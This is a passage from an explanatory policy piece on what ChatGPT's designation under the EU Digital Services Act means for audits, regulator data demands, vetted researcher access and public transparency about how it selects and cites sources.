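The law does not mention source rules or require balanced answers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the duty on media pluralism should cover how ChatGPT selects and cites publishers. That seems a natural reading, but OpenAI writes the first assessment itself and could treat the subject briefly. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, found that recommender systems, which choose what users see, were the hardest part of published assessments to evaluate. The assessments listed many measures but gave outsiders little way to check whether they worked.

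Auditors will have greater access. OpenAI must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors access to the data, computer systems, staff and premises they need. If they have reasonable doubts about compliance, they must run tests, including on algorithms. If the audit required it, an auditor could therefore inspect a block list and rerun a question without it. But the auditor judges whether OpenAI has met its legal duties, not whether a particular answer about turf was fair.

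The Commission and Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can also demand data from OpenAI and require it to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers will be able to get data. Those who meet the conditions can ask OpenAI directly for data that is already publicly accessible on its service. This might make large audits of citations easier, but the data would not include candidate pools. To get internal data, researchers have to apply through a regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks or the measures against them.

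*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers may request, including changelogs for content moderation systems and the results of tests on new features. Retrieval logs are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. Companies must publish a catalogue of available data, and researchers may ask for items outside it.

Researchers may have to wait months. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application and can extend that period in justified cases. The company then has 15 days to object, and the regulator has another 15 to respond. Mediation, if the company requests it and the regulator agrees, can add up to 65 working days. An application submitted at the start of January 2027 could remain in dispute until late August.

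A company can object that disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and under the regulation, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal. The other permitted objection, that the company has no access to the data, could be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI must keep the documents behind its risk assessments, but the DSA's rules for large search engines do not require it to save the candidate pool for each answer, and researchers cannot obtain pools it has deleted.

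Experience with the procedure is still limited. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using it to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors from news sites. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications the national regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to such research.

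The designation may also cover only part of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports that a request for the names of election candidates should fall under the new duties, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The outlet had not seen the full decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which would bring it into the risk assessment. The gap matters most for hidden source selection when ChatGPT answers without searching the web, because the designation centres on answers based on a web search.

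The public will see less than the regulators. OpenAI may remove confidential information and anything that would create security risks from its published reports, as long as it gives the authorities the full version and its reasons for removing material. Getting more from the authorities can be slow. In September 2024, someone complained to the European Ombudsman after the Commission refused to release a large social media platform's risk assessment for 2023. The Ombudsman found maladministration by the Commission in May 2026 (European Ombudsman, 2026).

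These rules give the parent no right to see why P was missing from one answer. The toxicologist could raise the matter with a regulator or a qualified researcher, but would need evidence of a wider problem. A single missing page is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.
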